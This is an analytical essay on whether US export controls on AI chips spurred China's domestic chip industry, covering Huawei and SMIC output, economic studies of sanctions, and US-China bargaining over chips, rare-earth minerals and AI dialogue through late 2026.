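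Other Chinese companies make AI chips, but they compete for the same scarce wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, the Beijing designer Cambricon aimed for 500,000 chips in 2026 and relied on SMIC, as Huawei does. It seems to be well short of its target. According to the research firm IDC, it accounted for 5 percent of the 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, or about 100,000.

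The most detailed count of AI chip shipments in China comes from IDC, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). In the first half of the year, Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips (34 percent of the market) and Huawei shipped 572,000 (28 percent). IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia's share was a little under two-thirds a year earlier. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half to match the estimate of 1.5 million for the year, which is possible because the 950DT was not due to enter mass production until then.

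The five largest Chinese makers together had 47 percent of the AI chips IDC counted. Adding smaller makers would bring the Chinese share to between 47 and 66 percent, which is consistent with the headline figure in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). However, IDC counted chips rather than computing power, and it did not say which Nvidia models it included or whether it counted smuggled ones. That may be why a Tom's Hardware headline put Nvidia's share at zero.

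Government support has also grown. The national fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), two and a half times as much as the first. Chinese companies now need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. In late 2025, officials also reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and told chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

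### Why Chinese AI models are a poor guide to Chinese chips

By most estimates the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by months, while Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years. Chinese developers still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia chips, so the short lag in models doesn't show that China has overcome the controls by making its own. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported in September 2026 that leading companies such as DeepSeek still largely relied on Nvidia chips.

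Chinese AI companies have obtained Nvidia chips by buying them before the rules took effect, buying the weaker versions that the rules allowed, and using smugglers. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that the Chinese internet company Tencent could power its Hunyuan-Large model with Nvidia's H20, which the controls did not cover at the time, because better software and modelling techniques got more out of weaker hardware. If they are right, Chinese companies could still build good models under the controls. But Nvidia supplied the chips, so the case is not evidence of what the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can make.

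The lag also depends on factors other than hardware. Training a model of a given quality takes less computing power every year as methods improve, and a developer who is behind can learn from the leader's published work or train on the output of its models. So a country with a twenty-fifth of the computing power would not necessarily be twenty-five times slower.

Chinese AI chips matter more for running models than for training them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and on paper they would equal about 80,000 H100s. A shortage of domestic AI chips would probably affect how many people can use Chinese models, and at what price, before it affected the models' quality.

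### Timing, documents, design and pace

The four tests that helped to identify Soviet reactions also apply to China. The timing counts against a strict claim that the 2022 rules caused China's AI chip industry, since the fund, the Ascend line and SMIC's 7-nanometre process all came first. The press reported on a second round of the fund in 2018, before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, although the round itself came a few months after the listing. But a company may react to a measure it expects, as in McNamara's thesis. Huawei built up stocks of foreign HBM in 2024, before the United States restricted HBM that December.

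Nobody has published the Chinese equivalent of Kataev's papers, so documents are of little help. Chinese leaders called for self-sufficiency in chips both before and after 2022. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cited industry observers who called the move to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. Such statements help Beijing by encouraging Americans to think that the controls have failed and discouraging Chinese companies from waiting for Nvidia to return.

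The chips' design is better evidence. Ascend chips do the same job as Nvidia's, but Huawei started on them before the controls, so they don't look like a symmetric response. Several features of the newest ones, however, make most sense as ways around American restrictions. The 950PR uses slower memory instead of the usual HBM, and Huawei aims it at processing the user's request before the model writes its answer, the stage of running a model that slower memory affects least. Because each Ascend chip is weak, Huawei joins 384 into one system, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), Huawei says that customers have more than 1,000 such systems using the 910C, which would be at least 384,000 chips.

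Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, a technique for stacking layers of transistors on top of each other. American and allied controls keep the most precise lithography machines from SMIC, so it cannot print transistors as small as TSMC's. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Stacking would fit more transistors into the same area without those machines. But Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip made this way only in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to have stacked chips.

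The size and pace of the controls' effect are the hardest to judge, because ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first rules, and demand for AI chips then rose sharply everywhere. Nvidia went from about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 to an estimated 5.9 million in 2026. Chinese production would surely have grown under any rules, but nobody knows by how much. Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, but a company in a booming market would want to do that anyway. Made in China 2025 doesn't give a usable comparison either, because its target covered components in general and China seems to have missed it by a wide margin in chips.

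### Comparing companies that the controls hit with companies they missed

Economists have tried to get round this problem by finding Chinese companies that were alike except for the controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier American rule. In 2006 the Commerce Department proposed to restrict 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. It dropped 18 after a review and issued the rule in June 2007. The paper compares companies that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after 2007. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opens between them after 2007 is the effect of the rule.

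Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to their earlier average, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Most of the response came from non-state companies. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded even more strongly, more than quadrupling their applications for related patents.

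This is good evidence that American controls can stimulate Chinese innovation, but there are reasons to be careful about applying it to AI chips. The reviewers chose which 18 categories to drop mainly by military value, and in 2006 China had launched a national plan for indigenous innovation. If the plan favoured militarily useful goods, it may have caused some of the increase. Patents also don't measure production, and Chinese local governments have paid companies to file them. Most importantly, the 2007 rule was much narrower than the rules since 2022, which try to hold back a whole industry by denying it chipmaking machines.

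Studies of the Entity List cover more recent years, but their findings conflict. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, followed companies on mainland Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that those on the Entity List had significantly higher patent filings and research spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, paired sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in research spending. The years are nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from which companies are in the sample and how the economists chose the comparison group. Both samples end in 2022, too early to show much about the export controls that began that October.

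The financial effects look clearer. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used a commercial database of company accounts and found that listed companies lost revenue, staff and assets. These losses fit either result on research, since a company can lose sales and still spend more on research, at least for a while.

All of these comparisons may miss part of the reaction. After 2019 any Chinese technology company could see what had happened to Huawei and start preparing for the same treatment. If listed and unlisted companies both raised their research spending in the same years, a comparison between them would show no effect. Researchers who studied the American and Soviet budgets had a similar difficulty, because reactions are hard to detect in the data when two governments anticipate each other.

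The controls may also have reduced what China can learn from abroad. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in fields that American policy restricted, relative to other fields. No other group's applications in China fell significantly. The loss is probably modest, because Chinese engineers can still read patents that American companies file in the United States.

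### A protected home market, or a slower climb

On one reading, the controls protected Huawei from foreign competition, as a tariff protects a new industry. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia, whose chips were better and whose software they already knew. Without American restrictions, Huawei would have struggled to find customers willing to put up with its early products, and would have had less money and feedback to improve them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly argued that Washington forced an American company to hand a market worth $50 billion to Huawei. He has a commercial interest in this argument, because Nvidia would gain from looser rules whether or not they weakened Huawei. But Liu and colleagues, who do not sell chips, found something similar in the 2007 case. IDC's figures also fit the argument. Nvidia shipped over 500,000 fewer chips in China in the first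 half of 2026 than a year earlier, while nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more.

Beijing restricts Nvidia chips that Washington would allow to be sold in China, which complicates this reading. It is evidently prepared to protect its market without American controls. Those who agree with Huang could reply that Beijing would never have risked these restrictions if American controls had not first made Nvidia an unreliable supplier and given Huawei time to improve. That is plausible, but nobody outside the Chinese government can check it.

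The other reading is that China would have replaced American chips anyway, and that the controls on equipment and memory have slowed it down. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, took this view in 2025 when it argued for keeping the controls. It said the equipment controls had held SMIC at 7 nanometres, and pointed out that under Huawei's own plans its 2026 chip would be weaker than its best existing one. Even assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, it found that this would not be enough. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many, which would mean the highest public estimate was too low by half, although foreign parts account for some of the unexpected output. The Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s were also too low.

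Huawei's pricing suggests that the ban on selling AI chips encourages China's chip industry, while the ban on selling equipment holds it back. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and blamed a component shortage, according to the business site Inc. Russia, a weak source for Chinese prices. If the report is right, Huawei can already sell every 950DT it makes, so keeping Nvidia out lets it charge more but cannot raise its output this year. The extra profit can pay for factories and memory plants that open later, but the equipment controls make them more expensive, as Epoch AI has argued.

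Without export controls, Huawei would probably still order its processors from TSMC and its memory from South Korea. It would have more and better AI chips than it does now, but China would make far fewer itself. The controls have probably raised China's own production capacity while reducing the total computing power that Chinese companies can get. The added capacity may well last longer than the loss of computing power, because SMIC's new production lines and CXMT's memory plants will still be there if Washington lifts the controls, just as Kontakt outlived the American weapon that prompted it.

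## Has China bargained over the export controls?

China has bargained over the controls since 2025, but it has seldom offered anything new in return for relief. It has conceded things for access, retaliated with export controls of its own, and refused some of the AI chips that Washington was willing to sell. It also kept building its own chips throughout. The other responses mostly followed particular American moves:

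| Date | American move | Chinese response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Third package of chip controls | Banned exports of several minerals to the United States | Retaliated |
| April 2025 | New tariffs, and a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Controlled exports of seven rare earths | Retaliated, mainly against the tariffs |
| Summer 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Released more rare-earth magnets, but discouraged companies from buying the H20 | Conceded, then refused |
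| September–October 2025 | Extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Widened its rare-earth controls | Retaliated |
| November 2025 | Suspended the subsidiaries rule | Suspended the wider controls and the minerals ban | Conceded |
| From December 2025 | Allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 | Limited imports | Refused in part |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese use of AI chips in other countries | Threatened countermeasures, but kept the minerals ban suspended | Undecided |

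### What China has conceded

Nvidia's H20 is the best example of an AI chip used as a bargaining chip. In April 2025 the Trump administration required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the sales, and in July the administration reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said American officials had used the H20 as a negotiating chip in the trade talks.

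He may have made the account neater afterwards. In April the government had told Nvidia it was worried that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Woolf's warning about starting from a successful deal and looking back for the pressure behind it applies here too. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) dates the controls on seven rare earths to April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The deal therefore mostly restored earlier trade, and by August each country had regained something it could buy freely until the spring.

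The truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, that October worked in much the same way. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the United States had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September, and China had answered the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved these measures. This is the clearest case so far of an American export control traded for a Chinese concession, but the American rule was only weeks old, and the controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in force. China's response fits Hayes's 1974 argument that each side needs bargaining chips of its own to cancel the other's.

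China has also promised to buy American farm goods. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China was on course to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other products. These purchases are part of the wider trade deal, which also covers tariffs, so it is hard to say whether China agreed to any of them in exchange for AI chips.

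### Minerals as counter-leverage

The minerals ban of December 2024 was a more direct answer to the chip controls. It covered gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond, and required stricter checks on graphite. According to American estimates cited in the Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produced 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony in 2025.

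Clayton and colleagues' point about suppliers that control nearly the whole market applies especially to gallium. With the earlier example's elasticity of two, losing a supplier with 99 percent of purchases would raise the effective price to 100 times its old level. The price would rise to five times its old level for graphite and about 1.6 times for antimony. These estimates are rough because the shares describe world production, not American purchases, but they suggest that the ban's force came from one or two of the minerals on the list.

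According to The Straits Times, the Chinese controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. They have also given other countries a reason to look for new suppliers. At a summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. If those deals lead to new mines and refineries, China will face the same problem Washington has with AI chips, because each use of the leverage encourages the target to become less dependent.

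So far Beijing has kept the option of reimposing the minerals ban. On 24 November the Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension applies to only one clause of the 2024 announcement. A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that she saw an extension of the suspension, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

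### The AI chips that Beijing turned down

At the end of July 2025, soon after China regained access to the H20, its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In August, officials pressed companies to avoid it. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The H20 was a weak chip by then, so China gave up less by refusing it than it would have by refusing a better one.

In December 2025 Trump offered a much better chip, the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, and wanted a quarter of the revenue for the American government. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the export controls, said in July 2026 that these exports had been minimal. In November, Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thought China was trying to build its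 own suite of chips and was probably many years behind.

By contrast, Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports, citing the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that the administration approved nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Both accounts can be right, because a licence permits a sale but doesn't require anyone to buy, and Beijing also requires its own approvals. IDC's count of Nvidia's shipments doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't separate the H200 from other models.

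Chinese companies seem to want American chips more than their government does. According to the committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, Nvidia showed the planned licence conditions for the H200 to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu early in 2026. The companies sent back edits, which suggests they were interested in the chip, and Teter joined a call with American agencies to explain the edits. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department changed anything as a result, and the department says that discussing conditions with licence applicants is longstanding practice.

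Beijing's reluctance may therefore be industrial policy, a bargaining position, or both. If officials wanted to hold out for better chips, they had reason to continue, because Washington offered the H200 a few months after they had discouraged purchases of the H20. It is unclear whether the refusal caused the better offer, since Nvidia was lobbying hard for the H200 at the same time.

### The truce and the rule of November 2026

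Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists what the first two meetings produced: new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. None of these outcomes directly concerned the chip controls.

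On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies from that requirement. The rule closed a route that Chinese companies had used to train and run models on Nvidia chips without importing any.

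The Ministry of Commerce expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" the next day and said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. It also said the rule went against understandings between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing apparently believed the truce ruled out further controls of this kind, but Washington evidently disagreed, or had come to disagree.

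In these talks, China seems to want mainly to stop new controls, and only secondarily to repeal the old ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. An agreement to stop new controls would look more like Weber's contingent restraint than a purchase, since each government would hold back a measure it could impose for as long as the other did the same.

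It is not yet clear whether China has responded to the chip rule. A week after the ministry's threat, China extended the suspension of the minerals ban, though it could have let the suspension lapse. On 30 November it imposed worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, citing national security. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* describes these controls as part of a series of measures testing the truce, but the ministry does not appear to have presented them as a reply to the chip rule. They may have been in preparation for months, which makes it hard to tell whether they were a response, as it was with Kontakt.

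### What the United States has asked for

In these talks, Washington asked mostly for rare earths, purchases of soybeans and other farm goods, and lower tariffs, none of which had anything to do with AI. At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that he would be asking him "to do some more for our farmers", and the working group that met in Beijing the following week discussed farm regulation and market access. Trump also wanted a quarter of H200 revenue, but that would come from the chip sales, not from the Chinese government.

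The licence terms are the closest thing to a military condition. The Commerce Department says they protect national security, but the buyers it approved included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Reuters reported that a university with close ties to the Chinese army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist.

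China and the United States have discussed AI safety, but separately from the chips. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, led by Bessent for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Ministry of Commerce as saying that the dialogue took place under the existing mechanism for trade consultations. The same officials were therefore discussing tariffs, minerals and AI risk, and could easily have linked them. After Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November.

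Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to let each government warn the other quickly of a serious incident, and that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Neither aim requires either government to give up AI chips. Both would benefit from a warning, so neither has much reason to demand a concession in return for it.

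After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said in a 2026 interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its own account, China said only that AI should remain under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and about two weeks later Washington issued its third package of chip controls. Neither agreement appears to have included any relaxation of the controls. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military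 Situations* (2026).

Trump went a little further on 20 November, when he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (NPR, via KJZZ, 2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a round of the dialogue for 27 November. By 4 December neither government seems to have announced that it had taken place, and there is no public evidence that it touched on AI chips. American officials said beforehand that Bessent's meeting with He in Shenzhen would cover safety protocols, standards for testing models, and the emergency channel. Chinese officials may well have raised the remote-access rule anyway, in Shenzhen or later.

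### Who would trade the controls, and who would not

The administration officially says the controls are not up for negotiation. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) describes a long quarrel behind that position. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted tighter controls, while Lutnick favoured a less restrictive approach. Bessent, the leading hawk, now defends the official position, but the year before he had presented the H20 as something to negotiate with.

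Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said Bessent was signalling that work with Beijing on AI risks would not mean loosening limits on AI chips. On this view, the controls are valuable because they deny China computing power, and giving them up for a safety promise would be a bad trade. The promise would be hard to verify, and China could break it and keep the extra chips. The objection is that controls, like SDI, cannot win a concession if the United States will never give them up. Defenders can answer that China was building its own AI chips anyway.

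Trump's position is less clear. He said in November that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept selling none. He suggested in a Fox News interview that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, might be available in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He also argued that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Jensen Huang has made the same case for years. Huang resigned from Nvidia in mid-November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of a Singapore company under investigation over chip smuggling. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which China denies. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

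Selling chips to China is a different policy from trading them for concessions. Someone who wants China to depend on American chips should want to sell them whether or not Beijing concedes anything. But if Chinese officials know Washington would sell anyway, they have no reason to offer anything in return. In terms of the earlier example, Washington is too unlikely to keep the controls after a refusal. It could get more for the H200 if it were clearly willing to go without the sales. For that purpose, Trump's remark about sending no chips at all was more useful than his remark about China making its own.

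Chinese officials describe the controls as an injury, not as something to bargain over. On 1 December a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the remote-access rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development, and defended China's own laws by saying "those who abuse unilateral sanctions are the ones who feel nervous". Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* carries the full statement. Xi was milder in Shenzhen, where he said the two countries should manage the disagreements they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation.

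Scholars quoted in Chinese state media mostly stay close to the official position. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the Ministry of Commerce, called the extended suspension of the minerals ban "continued goodwill and flexibility within the existing consultation framework" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said Washington should take concrete steps to undo the harm. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was more pessimistic. He called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not think it would change the "fundamental choices the US has made to engage in strategic competition".

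A large trade is also harder because Beijing has reason to doubt that Trump could deliver his side. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat that as a red line. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Chinese see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

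### What would show that the price has fallen

As Huawei's chips improve, Beijing should be willing to give up less for Nvidia's. This change would be hard to see from outside, because Beijing can refuse an offer for other reasons. Suppose access to Nvidia's H200 is worth 10 units to China while Huawei can make very few chips, and 6 once Huawei can make more. If Washington asks for a concession that China values at 8, Beijing accepts at first and later refuses. But if the leadership also values keeping Nvidia out at 3, because that helps Huawei hold on to its customers, access is worth only 7 from the start, and Beijing refuses even before Huawei improves.

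Beijing's handling of the H200 looks more like protection of its own chip industry than a sign that China no longer needs American chips. The reported price rise for Huawei's 950DT suggests that Chinese AI chips are still scarce. If Beijing limits imports during a domestic shortage, it is giving up computing power now to build a larger industry later. The anger over the remote-access rule also suggests that American chips still matter a good deal, since a country with enough of its own would have little reason to mind losing access to rented ones abroad.

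Better evidence would come from what Chinese companies buy when they are free to choose. If Beijing stopped requiring approval for chip imports and Alibaba and ByteDance still bought mostly from Huawei, that would suggest access to Nvidia chips had become less valuable to China for reasons other than policy. A fall in smugglers' prices for Nvidia chips would also suggest this, if supply had not grown. So would a Chinese refusal of Blackwell chips offered without conditions, although Beijing might refuse them to protect domestic chipmakers.

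Beijing's demands may also change. A China that builds its own AI chips needs foreign chipmaking equipment and memory more than foreign processors, at least until it can make the equipment and memory too. If its chip production is growing, its negotiators will probably care less about the H200 and more about equipment. Lee's view that the MATCH Act is a red line fits this, but Beijing also objected to equipment controls before 2026. It would take a clear shift in what Beijing offers for processors and for equipment to show that its priorities had changed.

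January 2027 will bring a modest test of whether the controls still hurt China badly. The truce expires on 10 January and the suspension of the minerals ban on 27 January. If Beijing lets either lapse and names the remote-access rule as the reason, it will have risked its tariff relief for American computing power, which would be strong evidence that the controls still hurt. If it renews both while the rule stands, that could mean that Huawei has made the rule easier to live with, or that Beijing cares more about tariffs.
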